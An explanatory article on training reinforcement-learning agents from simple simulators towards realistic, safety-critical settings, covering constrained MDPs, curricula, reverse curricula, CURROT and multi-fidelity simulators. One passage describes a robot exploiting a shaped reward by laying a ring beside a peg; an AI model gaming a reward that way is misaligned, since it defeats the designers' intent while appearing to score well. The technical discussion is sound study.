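# Training AI agents from simple to realistic environments before safety-critical use

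## What is training from simple to realistic environments?

In training from simple to realistic environments, developers start an AI agent in a simple setting, often a simulator, and move it in steps towards the target environment, the conditions in which they intend to use it. A robot that will deliver parcels along city pavements might start in a computer model of an empty street, move to a more detailed model with pedestrians, and reach a real street last. The method draws on curriculum learning, the study of the order in which a learner should meet its tasks, and on safe reinforcement learning, the study of agents that have to keep harm within limits.

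Supporters of training from simple to realistic environments say that the agent learns faster, does less damage while learning, and is safer once trained. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a robot can learn quickly in a simulator and still run into people on the street.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher in future. For the delivery robot, the *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the robot, the kerb and the people are and how far away the address is. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as rolling forward or turning. The *reward* is the score for that step. The *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing actions, now usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into movements. An *episode* is one complete attempt at the task,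 here one delivery. The aim of training is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward per episode.

Sorokin, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Navigate Sidewalks in Outdoor Environments*, built a similar robot, a four-legged machine that follows a map route along pavements and avoids obstacles and pedestrians. Each training episode started 10 to 15 metres from the goal, and at every step the policy chose a speed and a turn. The robot earned 10 points for coming within half a metre of the goal and lost 10 for hitting something, leaving the pavement or using up 150 steps. It also earned a small reward for progress towards the goal and lost a hundredth of a point at each step, to discourage it from standing idle.

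An agent usually starts with a random policy, so at first the robot moves erratically and learns about the ten-point penalty for collisions by colliding with something.

### Safety as a limit on cost

That scoring scheme gives a collision and a late arrival the same penalty. A designer could penalize collisions more heavily, but the right amount is hard to know. The robot may gain by squeezing past pedestrians if the penalty is too small, or do best by never leaving the depot if it is too large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that penalties can encourage safe behaviour but rarely guarantee it, and advises keeping "what we want" separate from "what must not happen."

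The standard model for doing so is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes the loop above mathematically: the states, the actions, the rewards, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. The constrained version, which Eitan Altman set out in 1999, adds a second number, the *cost*, to record unsafe events, and a *cost limit*. With one kind of cost, the formulation that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) give in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* is

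$$\max_{\pi}\; R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

Here π is the policy and *d* is the cost limit. *R*(π) is the policy's expected reward, meaning its total reward in an episode averaged over all the ways the episode can go, and *C*(π) is its expected cost, defined the same way. Both totals discount each successive step by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1, so later events count for less. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at or below the limit. If the robot's cost is 1 for each collision with a person and 0 otherwise, then, ignoring γ, a limit of 0.001 allows an average of one collision per thousand deliveries. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit.

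Many algorithms solve this problem by adjusting the penalty during training. They multiply the cost by a weight and subtract the result from the reward, raising the weight while the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. The designer only has to decide how much harm is tolerable, which is easier than deciding how many minutes of delay a collision is worth. However, these algorithms raise the weight only after collisions have happened.

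When a safety constraint limits only an average, the best policy may cause as much harm as the limit allows. Suppose a short cut through a crowd causes 0.004 expected collisions per trip, the long way round causes none, and the limit is an average of 0.001 per trip. A robot that maximises reward within this limit will take the short cut on one trip in four, at random. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways to write a safety constraint, several of which are stricter. One caps the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in the episode. Another requires a measure of unsafe behaviour to stay under a threshold at every step, with probability 1. Such hard constraints suit medical treatment or planetary exploration, but they are difficult to learn under, and Kushwaha and colleagues note that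 engineers often enforce them with an external filter that blocks unsafe actions.

### Why trial and error is dangerous

A deployment is safety-critical when a mistake can injure people or seriously damage property or the machine itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to such settings because it often assumes that the agent can return to any earlier state and try again, which a robot that has rolled under a lorry cannot do. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020) notes that physical systems may break before the agent has finished exploring. But the agent cannot skip exploration. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) explains that the agent learns good behaviour partly by entering unknown states, where an unsafe action can be catastrophic.

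The agent therefore has to be safe both during and after training. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) uses the term *safe deployment* for methods whose finished policy respects the safety constraints, even if the agent may break them during training, and *safe exploration* for methods that respect them during training as well. The definition in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) allows for constraints in either phase or both, "the learning and/or deployment processes", while Kushwaha and colleagues ask for safety in both. According to *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, most methods in 2020 offered no assurance of safety during training.

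The gap arises because the formula above constrains only the final policy. A robot that hits a thousand people during training still satisfies it if the final policy is flawless. To measure violations during training, researchers add up the cost above the limit over the whole of training, a total known as violation regret.

Collisions in early training hurt nobody if they happen in a simulator. *Design and Implement an Enhanced Simulator for Autonomous Delivery Robot* (Tian and Shi, 2022) argues for simulating delivery robots partly because a failed algorithm or programming error then can't harm pedestrians or damage property.

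### What a curriculum is

A curriculum is a sequence of training environments or tasks, called *stages*, ordered so that earlier ones prepare the agent for later ones. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, illustrate the idea with Quick Chess, a children's game that starts with pawns on a five-by-five board, then adds the king, and works up to full chess. Their formal definition also allows a branching graph, in which one task can build on several others, provided that every path ends at the target task. In practice most curricula are simple sequences, and people write most of them by hand.

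The survey divides curriculum learning into three parts, and *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) still describes this division as generally accepted.

*Task generation* produces the intermediate tasks, usually by changing an environment's settings, such as the length of the robot's route, the width of the pavement or the number of pedestrians. One technique in the survey rewinds the environment to a few steps before a mistake and lets the agent continue from there. For a delivery robot, this is possible only in simulation.

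*Sequencing* puts the tasks in order. The designer also has to decide whether the agent moves on after a fixed number of episodes, when its results stop improving, or when it reaches some standard. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a curriculum that used a standard, advancing the agent whenever its mean reward passed a baseline. The agent started in an arena with at most two tiles and ten obstacles, and each new lesson added two more tiles, up to twenty.

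*Transfer learning* carries knowledge from one training stage to the next. The simplest method is to start each stage with the policy learned in the previous one.

Narvekar and colleagues define the purpose of this training as better performance or faster training on the final tasks, and do not include harm in the definition. They also ask whether the time an agent spends in early stages should count against the method, a question that matters for harm. They answer that it depends on how many resources those stages use. The same reasoning applies to accidents, since a thousand collisions in a simulator do almost no damage, while ten on a pavement could end the project.

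A curriculum can also prepare an agent poorly. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), another textbook, recommends keeping some earlier cases in the training mix and checking that the last stage covers the conditions of use. Otherwise, the policy may lose simple skills, or do well on the curriculum but badly in the target environment.

### Three meanings of "simpler"

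An early stage can be simpler because its task is easier. In the robotics textbook's example, a legged robot first walks on level ground at modest speeds and later has to handle rough terrain and pushes. For the delivery robot, an easy task might be a short trip along a wide, quiet pavement. This trip can take place on a real pavement, where the robot can still hit somebody.

A stage can also be simpler because its simulator has lower *fidelity*, meaning it reproduces the target environment less closely. Sorokin and colleagues began training in an abstract world that contained little more than walkable ground and obstacles. It generated experience over ten times faster than CARLA, the detailed driving simulator they used next. In *ACuTE*, Shukla, Thierauf and colleagues (2022) changed fidelity and difficulty separately. Their robot had to gather wood and stone and craft an axe. They worked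 out a good order of tasks in a crude grid world, rebuilt the same tasks in a physics simulation, trained the agent there, and put the resulting policy on a physical robot. Within each simulator, they made the tasks progressively harder by changing the size of the area, the objects in it and the goal. Only the list of tasks carried over from the grid world to the physics simulation, because a policy for one would not fit the observations and actions of the other.

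Finally, the environment may make mistakes less harmful. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, compare this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels, then with an adult ready to catch the child, then with elbow and knee guards. The child still rides a real bicycle on a real road. In their method, an automatic teacher returns the agent to a safe state whenever it enters a dangerous one. Each such return is called an *intervention*.

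These three kinds of simplicity affect safety differently. An easier task is mainly meant to speed up learning. A simulator prevents physical harm however hard the task is, but it introduces the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a policy's results in simulation and in the target environment. A forgiving environment lets the agent learn on the real machine as long as the safeguard works. Designers often change more than one of these at once. For example, in URBAN-SIM, the street simulator in *Towards Autonomous Micromobility through Scalable Urban Simulation* (2025), pedestrians and cyclists react to the robot as it moves, which makes the simulation more realistic and probably also makes the street harder to cross.

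### Learning stages and testing stages

An agent can finish its training in simulation before it reaches a real street. Sorokin and colleagues first trained a "teacher" policy by trial and error in an abstract simulated world, giving it a bird's-eye view that no real robot has. They then trained a "student" policy in the more realistic CARLA simulator to copy the teacher using realistic sensors. The robot walked 3.2 kilometres on the pavements of Atlanta without further training. Human supervisors took over when it came too close to people, strayed off the pavement or had to cross a road.

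Real-world testing still exposed failures that were hard to predict from the simulation results. Three students, which processed camera images in different ways, succeeded in 73%, 63% and 78% of episodes in simulation, but in 25%, 7% and 83% of runs on a real outdoor obstacle course. The 83% figure is based on few runs, three of which failed.

Other projects continue training the agent in the real world. Turchetta and colleagues argue that much of a self-driving car's training has to take place on a physical car. This carries a different kind of risk from testing alone, because an agent that is still learning tries actions that nobody has checked. Each update also changes its policy somewhat, so earlier test results may no longer apply, whereas each trial of a fixed policy adds to what developers know about it.

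### History

Animal trainers used graded steps, which they called shaping, long before computer scientists did. *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (Selfridge, Sutton and Barto, 1985) describes an early experiment with a trial-and-error learner. The simulated learner had to balance a pole on a cart that ran along a short track, and its only outside feedback came when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of the track. On a two-metre track, it failed more than 250 times before it could balance the pole for 10,000 time steps, a little over three minutes. When it started on a 4.8-metre track and moved to four, three and then two metres, it failed 82 times in total.

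The result with a heavier pole is less clear-cut. The learner failed 86 times when it trained only on the heavier pole. When it first practiced with a pole a tenth of the weight, it failed 68 times in practice and then 20 times with the heavier pole, for a total of 88. The easy stage therefore helped only if failures in practice matter less than failures with the heavier pole.

Selfridge and colleagues also tested something like a safety rule: a small penalty for holding the pole within one degree of vertical. The learner cut its time in that region from 22% to 8%. A larger penalty cut it further, but the learner then failed more often to balance the pole. A separate cost limit is one way to control that trade-off. Learning on physical equipment came later. Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, reported what they believed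 to be the first reinforcement learning controller to learn in real time on a real pendulum.

The best-known early case is Elman (1993), *Learning and development in neural networks*, which trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. The network failed when given the full range of sentences at once. It succeeded when Elman began with 10,000 simple sentences and replaced a quarter of them with complex ones in each of four further phases. It also succeeded on the full range when its memory started at three or four words and grew, so that the learner started simple instead of the material. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut disputed the finding in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, which reported that similar networks did not need a simple start and that holding back complex sentences often hindered them.

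Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, named the method in machine learning and formally defined it as a series of training distributions, each more varied than the last, that ends with the target distribution. In one of their experiments, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It made the fewest errors when it spent the first half of the available training time on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Like Elman's network, it learned from a fixed set of examples and took no actions, so neither experiment provides evidence about harm.

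Turchetta and colleagues believed in 2020 that they were the first to use a curriculum to keep an agent safe. Results since then have been mixed. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks with cost limits, compares curriculum training with direct training on its hardest tasks. Curriculum training improved results for a simulated walker and a simulated humanoid, but not in a task called Point Goal.

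## Why can starting simple speed up learning, and when does it not?

An agent that learns from reward can't improve until it earns some. In many tasks the natural reward comes only at the end, such as when a robot delivers a parcel, and an untrained agent acting at random may never get that far. Researchers call this the exploration problem. Curricula save the most time when this problem is severe and often save little when it is absent.

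### A lock with 20 steps

In a simple example, an agent must make 20 correct choices in a row to open a lock. Each choice has two options, and a wrong one ends the attempt. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. If it guesses at every step, it opens the lock with probability (1/2)²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 attempts on average. Every failed attempt earns the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from its failures.

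If the agent starts one step from the end, it has an even chance of opening the lock, so it needs two attempts on average and learns the last choice from the reward. When it then starts two steps from the end, it has to guess only the earlier choice, which again takes about two attempts. If it moves back a step after each success, it learns the whole sequence in about 40 attempts, about 20 of which fail, because the attempts needed for the 20 choices add up (20 × 2) instead of multiplying (2²⁰).

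This only works if the trainer can place the agent at any step. In a simulator, that means loading a saved state. A real robot has to be carried or driven there, and nobody can safely set up a state such as the middle of a skid.

The saving also depends on how scarce the reward is. If the agent earned a point for each correct choice, it could start from the first step every time and learn the lock in about 21 attempts, again with about 20 failures. But these intermediate rewards are hard to design for real tasks. For example, if a robot is supposed to put a ring on a peg and earns more reward the closer the ring is to the bottom of the peg, it learns to lay the ring beside the peg instead.

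### Working backwards from the goal

The ring example comes from *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017), which turned the idea of starting near the end into a general method. Narvekar and colleagues trace the idea to an older technique called learning from easy missions.

The method starts from one state in which the task is complete, such as the ring at the bottom of the peg. The simulated robot makes short series of random movements from there, and the states it passes through become new starting points. It then practises from a sample of them. The algorithm keeps the starting points from which the robot succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time, because the robot learns little from those where it almost always fails or almost always succeeds. Random movements from these produce the next set of starting points, farther from the completed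 task. Each round also includes some old starting points so that the robot doesn't forget how to complete the task from them.

Florensa and colleagues assume that the trainer can reset the robot to any state, knows at least one state in which the task is complete, and can rely on random movements to lead from that state to every relevant starting point and back. The last assumption fails if an important step is irreversible. They ran all their experiments in simulation.

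In one task, a robot arm had to fit a ring onto a tight peg. In another, it had to insert a key, turn it, push it and turn it back. With ordinary training, which spread starting points evenly over the whole area, the arm succeeded only about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key. Those successes came from starts where the ring was already on the peg or the key was almost in its final position. With the reverse curriculum, the arm also succeeded from a wide range of distant starts.

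### When the stages cost less than the target

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, state the general condition for a curriculum to save effort:

$$N_1 + N_2 + \dots + N_L < N_{\text{direct}}$$

Here *N*₁ is the number of samples, or practice attempts, that the agent needs to learn the first stage, *N*₂ is the number it then needs to learn the second, and so on up to the target task, stage *L*. *N*<sub>direct</sub> is the number it needs to learn the target task without a curriculum. For the lock, 40 is less than 1,048,576. In the 1985 balancing experiments, practice with the light pole narrowly fails the test if we count failures instead of samples, since there were 88 failures with it and 86 without it.

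Bu and colleagues study language models that solve problems in a chain of reasoning steps and are rewarded only for a correct answer. They prove that with a curriculum, the number of samples needed can grow roughly in proportion to the length of the chain instead of exponentially. In a small test, a model had to find out which three of eight binary digits determined the answer. One curriculum lengthened the chain a step at a time. Another gave the model most of the correct reasoning as a hint and gradually shortened the hint, so the model started near the end, like the agent at the lock. Both needed 76 samples, while direct training needed about 1.6 million. But the curricula also used checks on partial answers or pieces of the correct solution, which direct training did not have.

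The number of samples needed also depends on how well the agent has to master each stage. The analysis in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) assumes that early tasks are simpler and that the agent can move on from them with larger errors than are allowed at the end. Requiring near-perfect results at every stage, as a designer might for safety, reduces the number of samples saved.

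### How close the stages have to be

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum*, prove a similar result for an agent that solves a sequence of closely related tasks. The agent begins each task with the policy from the previous one, and starts some episodes in states that policy tends to reach. In an environment with *S* states and a curriculum of *K* tasks, the number of policy updates grows in proportion to *K* × *S*, and each update needs a number of samples that grows as *S*³. The earlier guarantee for direct training from an arbitrary policy involved numbers of the order of *S* to the power 2*S*³, which for ten states is a 1 followed by 2,000 zeros. These guarantees give an amount of training that is enough, so they don't prove that direct training has to take that long.

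The theorem's assumptions are strict. The agent needs a nearly optimal policy for the first task, which is easy to provide if that task is, say, to stand still. Neighbouring tasks may differ only by an amount that shrinks as 1/*S*², so a larger environment needs more stages. Only the reward may change between tasks, not the effects of the agent's actions. Moving from a simulator to a street changes those effects, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

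The experiments also tested cases that the theory doesn't cover. A simulated four-legged robot in a maze couldn't reach the final goal without a curriculum. Four simulated robots that learned to move at increasing speeds benefited less. After a million steps, the humanoid scored about 3,170 with a curriculum and the new method, and about 2,760 when trained directly at the final speed. The two-legged walker scored about 4,130 with the curriculum and 4,210 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Unlike the robot in the maze, these robots earned some reward whether or not they had reached the target speed, so exploration was less of a problem even without a curriculum.

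Gradual domain adaptation, a neighbouring field, provides theory about changing conditions. It studies classifiers whose data drift away from what they were trained on. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) analyses a classifier that is first trained on labelled examples. At each later stage it receives only unlabelled examples, which it labels itself and then trains on. If the data shift only a little, most of these labels are right and the classifier can adapt, but after a large shift it trains on its own mistakes.

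Kumar and colleagues prove that one stage multiplies the classifier's error by at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\rho R}$$

plus some further error because the data are limited and no classifier may fit them perfectly. Here ρ is the largest distance that any example has to move between stages, and 1/*R* is the margin, the distance that the classifier tries to keep between the examples and its dividing line. If the shift is a tenth of the margin, the factor is about 2.2. If it is nine tenths, the factor is 20, and for shifts as large as the margin there is no guarantee at all. The factors multiply over successive stages, and Kumar and colleagues construct cases in which the error does grow exponentially. Small steps therefore keep the error per stage down, but many stages can still add up to a large error.

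Wang, Li and Zhao (2022) later proved a less pessimistic bound in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, with error growing only in proportion to the number of stages. This implies that there is a best number of stages, since each extra stage adds both data and some error. The bound also favours the shortest path from the starting data to the target, as do curricula based on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as efficiently as possible.

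In one experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a classifier trained on nearly upright handwritten digits had to read digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. It reached 33% accuracy when it adapted directly to those angles and 88% when it adapted through gradually increasing angles. When the intermediate stages mixed upright digits with a growing share of fully rotated ones, accuracy was 33.5%. If this carries over to agents, gradually adding real-world episodes to simulated ones would not work as well as making the simulator more realistic in small steps. However, agents usually continue to receive rewards at each stage, which gives them a way to correct errors that these classifiers lacked.

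Steps can also be too small. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses language models that generate answers, keep the correct ones and train on them. The more problems a model solves, the more it has to train on in the next round. Liu and colleagues prove that going from easy to hard gives a better guarantee than a fixed mixture of difficulties only if the steps in difficulty are moderate, the model sees enough questions, and it is already good enough to make use of them. In an experiment on finding shortest paths, the curriculum generally started to beat the mixture at 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round.

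They also tested ten kinds of mathematics problem on which the schedule made a measurable difference. Training strictly on easy, then medium, then hard problems beat the mixture on six kinds and did worse on four, with results ranging from 10.6 percentage points better to 6.6 points worse. On nine of the ten, the best schedule shifted towards harder problems but kept every level of difficulty in each round.

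### When order makes little difference

In the largest test of ordering, *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers on four datasets, showing them the easiest images first, the hardest first, or in random order. With a normal amount of training, none of these did significantly better than ordinary training on the full dataset. Starting with easy images did help when training was very short, or when Wu and colleagues had scrambled 20% to 80% of the labels. With scrambled labels, some of the best schedules left out the mislabelled images.

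This is not surprising because, unlike with the lock, each image came with a label, so the network could learn from a hard example without first stumbling on the right answer. Wu and colleagues warn against applying their results to very different kinds of training. The benefit in short runs fits a theoretical result, described in the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), that predicts the greatest speed-up at the beginning of training. The textbook adds that teachers can rarely rank examples by difficulty in practice, which may explain why curricula are not more common.

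Reinforcement learning does not guarantee a benefit either. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compared easy-to-hard with random order for language models learning deductive reasoning, and found no consistent advantage for the same amount of training, whether the models learned from worked examples or from rewards. This may be because the models could already solve enough of the hard problems to earn some reward. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), the number of problems too hard to give the model any useful reward fell over three rounds of a curriculum, as would be expected if curricula help mainly by making rewards attainable.

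Order can also change which skills the agent ends up with. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), models trained from easy to hard did better on hard problems, while the reverse order favored easy ones. Neither order matched an even mixture overall. Filling 20% of the training data with problems from earlier stages mainly helped the models retain the easier skills. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) calls it an open question whether language models keep improving as the problems get harder.

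### Habits that the agent has to unlearn

An easy stage can slow learning if it rewards the wrong behaviour. Suppose the practice lock differs from the real one at one step, and the agent now makes the practised choice there 99% of the time. It has only a 1% chance of trying the correct option each time it reaches that step, so it needs about 100 tries on average to find it, while an untrained agent needs two. If the agent makes the wrong choice 99.9% of the time after more practice, it needs about 1,000.

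Florensa and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simulated maze. In some runs of ordinary training, the first few successes all happened to start on one side of the goal. The agent learned to move in the same direction from everywhere, and some of the resulting policies reached the goal only from that side. The reverse curriculum made this less likely because its first starting points surrounded the goal. A curriculum with early starting points all on one side would presumably have made it more likely.

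Training on tasks that are too easy can also reduce performance. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the largest model's score on a set of easy mathematics problems fell from 97.9% to 96.7% after three rounds of training on its own correct answers.

### Fewer attempts and less harm

A curriculum that speeds up learning reduces harm only if the attempts it avoids would have been harmful. An agent choosing at random at the lock fails about a million times before its first success, but half of those failures happen at the first step and, on average, only one happens at the last. With the reverse curriculum, the agent fails an average of once at each step. If only a wrong first choice injures somebody, the curriculum cuts the expected number of injuries from 524,288 to one. If only a wrong last choice does, the expected number is one either way, even though the curriculum avoids more than a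 million attempts.

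## How can training be moved step by step towards a known target?

A delivery company can often describe the conditions its robot will face, such as how long the trips are, how wide the pavements are and how many people use them. Designers can then move training towards those conditions, either by changing the settings of one simulator or by switching to more realistic simulators.

### Contexts

A *context* is a list of settings that defines one version of an environment. For the delivery robot, it might be a trip of 200 metres, a pavement two metres wide and 15 pedestrians. Because real trips vary, designers describe the *target* as a probability distribution over contexts, usually written μ. Training aims for the policy with the highest expected return across this distribution, where the *return* is the total reward in an episode. The policy receives the context as an input, so a single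 policy can make the robot drive differently on wide and narrow pavements.

A curriculum is a sequence of distributions that starts with easy contexts and ends at the target distribution μ. *Self-Paced Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an early paper on this approach, notes that designers usually know the target but seldom know how fast to move towards it.

### Letting the agent's results set the pace

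In self-paced reinforcement learning, the agent's own results determine the speed. Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning*, choose the policy π and the training distribution *p* together:

$$\max_{p,\,\pi}\; J(\pi, p) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \mu)$$

*J*(π, *p*) is the expected return when the contexts come from *p*. The second term penalizes distance from the target, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight α sets the strength of this penalty.

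The algorithm alternates between training the policy on contexts drawn from *p* and adjusting *p* while the policy stays fixed. For the first few rounds α is zero, so *p* shifts towards contexts in which the agent already does well. After that, the algorithm resets α each round to make the penalty a fixed share of the average reward the agent has just earned, so the penalty pulls *p* more strongly towards the target when the agent is more successful. A separate limit stops *p* from changing much in one round, because the algorithm judges the agent from a limited number of episodes.

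A related version replaces the weight with a threshold, keeping *p* as close to the target as possible while the agent's average return stays above a set level. Klink, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning via Constrained Optimal Transport*, found that this can fail by skipping tasks of intermediate difficulty. Suppose the agent has to succeed half the time, and it always reaches goals one metre away but never reaches goals ten metres away. A curriculum with half its goals at each distance would meet the threshold. Kumar and colleagues' digit classifier did badly on such a mixture of the easiest and hardest cases.

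The KL divergence makes this worse because it ignores how far apart two contexts are. If every target goal is exactly ten metres away, practice at nine metres counts as no closer to the target than practice at one metre. Klink and colleagues avoided the problem in 2020 by using only Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, which shift smoothly from one place to another. But a single bell curve can't represent a target with two separate clusters, such as short trips in a town centre and long ones in the suburbs.

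### CURROT

The 2022 paper's solution is CURROT, short for "curricula via optimal transport". It measures closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to travel, on average, to turn one distribution into another by the most efficient route. If all practice goals are one metre away and all target goals are ten metres away, the distance is nine metres. If each update may move the goals by at most one metre, the curriculum needs at least nine updates. It needs more if the agent stalls, because CURROT also requires the agent to do well enough in every context it trains on:

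$$\min_{p}\; W(p, \mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, c) \ge \delta \;\text{ wherever } p(c) > 0, \qquad W(p, q) \le \varepsilon$$

*W* is the Wasserstein distance, *q* is the current training distribution, and ε is the largest permitted step, one metre in the example. *J*(π, *c*) is the expected return in a single context *c*, and δ is the threshold. If the threshold is an 80% success rate, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time at five metres but 50% at six, the goals stay at five metres until the agent improves. Because the threshold applies to each context separately, success on easy goals can't compensate for failure on impossible ones.

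In practice, CURROT represents the distribution by a few hundred sample contexts. The version that Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2023) describe in *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* works as follows:

1. Train on the starting contexts until the average return reaches the threshold.
2. Train on the current contexts and record the return in each episode, keeping successes and recent failures in separate lists.
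3. Estimate the return in untried contexts from the results in similar ones.
4. Move any context that has fallen below the threshold back to one where the agent has succeeded.
5. Pair each practice context with a target context so that the total distance is as small as possible. Move each one towards its partner, by at most ε, to the closest point where the estimated return passes the threshold.
6. Repeat from step 2.

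If no nearby context passes in step 5, the algorithm takes the one with the highest estimated return. The agent can end up training below the threshold because of this rule or because an estimate was wrong.

### How well CURROT works

In one of the 2023 experiments, a simulated agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and fetch a box from the next room. The context set the starting positions of the agent and the objects, giving 81,920 possible tasks. The curriculum began with the agent right in front of the box, much like Florensa and colleagues' reverse curriculum. With CURROT, the agent mastered the task in all 20 runs. Direct training worked in some runs and failed in others, depending on whether the agent happened to find enough rewards early. With three other automatic curricula, which choose tasks by signals such as learning progress and have no target distribution, the agent learned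 more slowly than with direct training.

In another experiment, the target tasks formed two clusters. The agent had to steer through a narrow gate on either the left or the right side of a wall. CURROT started with wide gates near the middle, then gradually narrowed them and moved them to both sides. The older self-paced method, which could only draw training tasks from a single bell curve, prepared the agent for only one of the two positions.

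Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning using Optimal Transport via Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proposed a simpler alternative called GRADIENT. It computes the whole path from the starting distribution to the target in advance and uses the agent's average return only to decide when to take the next step. GRADIENT did as well as CURROT on the locked door, but worse when the agent had to reach goals with increasing precision in an area where walls made many of them unreachable. As the required precision rose, GRADIENT's fixed path included more impossible tasks, while CURROT kept looser requirements for the goals inside walls. Only an agent trained solely on reachable goals did better than the one trained with CURROT.

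CURROT also did well at training a simulated two-legged walker to cross obstacles. In earlier tests on this task, self-paced training often did significantly worse than choosing tasks at random. In the 2022 comparison, which used 32 runs per setting, CURROT beat every other method when most obstacle courses were impossible. When most were trivial, CURROT and one earlier method beat the rest.

All this depends on a good measure of how similar two contexts are. In a maze where the agent had to learn to reach goals on the far side of a long wall, CURROT achieved an average return of 0.62 when it measured the distance between goals along the shortest walkable path. It achieved zero with straight-line distance, because two goals on opposite sides of the wall then count as close even though the routes to them are very different. *Tracking Control for a Spherical Pendulum via Curriculum Reinforcement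 Learning* (2023), which uses CURROT to teach a robot to follow paths, also calls the distance measure crucial.

The number of settings matters too. Klink and colleagues tested up to 30 settings in the gate task, where the results depended on the starting contexts and step size. *Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists scaling to many settings as a design challenge.

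### Working out the curriculum in a cheaper world

A designer can make a trip one metre longer, but there is often no intermediate step between a grid world and a physics simulator, or between a simulator and a real street. To raise fidelity, the designer therefore has to decide what to transfer from each environment to the next and when to switch.

Shukla and colleagues used a method called ACuTE to teach a robot to gather materials and craft an axe. ACuTE carries over only the list of tasks from the grid world, and translates each setting with a simple formula. It multiplies lengths by 0.4 to get metres, so a 10-by-10 grid becomes a room of four by four metres. The numbers of trees and rocks stay the same.

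To find a good curriculum in the grid world, the programme generates 20 random first tasks, trains an agent on each until it succeeds 85% of the time, and keeps the four that took the fewest episodes. It then tries 20 possible second tasks after each of those four, again keeps the best four sequences, and continues until the curriculum has four tasks.

In the physics simulator, the agent trained with this curriculum reached the required standard about 54 million time steps sooner than one that learned from scratch, and 21 million sooner than the best of three established methods for speeding up learning. Shukla and colleagues then added fires that ended the episode with a large penalty if the robot touched one. With the fires added, learning from scratch failed to produce a successful policy within 100 million steps, while ACuTE succeeded 46 million steps sooner than the next-fastest method.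 These results show faster learning, but Shukla and colleagues don't report how often the robot touched a fire during training.

They also added random errors to the translated settings. The errors made little difference in the task without fires. In the task with fires, the agent took longer on the early stages but still learned faster than with the other methods. A rough translation may therefore be good enough, but a person has to write it. The search also never uses results from the more realistic simulator to correct the curriculum.

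### Moving back to a simpler simulator

*Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators* (Cutler, Walsh and How, 2014) lets the agent move in both directions along a chain of simulators that ends in the real world. The aim is to do each piece of learning in the least realistic simulator that still provides useful information.

The agent treats an action's outcome as known once it has tried the action a set number of times. After a long enough run of situations with known outcomes, it moves up a level and keeps its estimates of how good each action is. If it discovers something new at the higher level and is then about to try an action it hasn't explored at the level below, it goes back down. The lower simulator now includes the new findings, so the agent can look for a better plan there.

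In a small example, an agent chose among five actions, and the actions that looked best in two simulators were not the best in reality. The agent needed 100 real attempts without simulators, 80 when it could only move to more realistic environments, and 60 when it could also move back to simpler ones.

The method assumes that each simulator is optimistic, meaning that it may overrate an action but never underrates it by more than a known amount. An action that looks bad in such a simulator is therefore bad in reality, and Cutler and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent won't try it at higher levels. If a simulator were too pessimistic, the agent might never try the best action. But optimism can also make training less safe. A simulator that ignores skidding will make fast, tight turns look good, and the agent may have to spin the real car to learn that they aren't.

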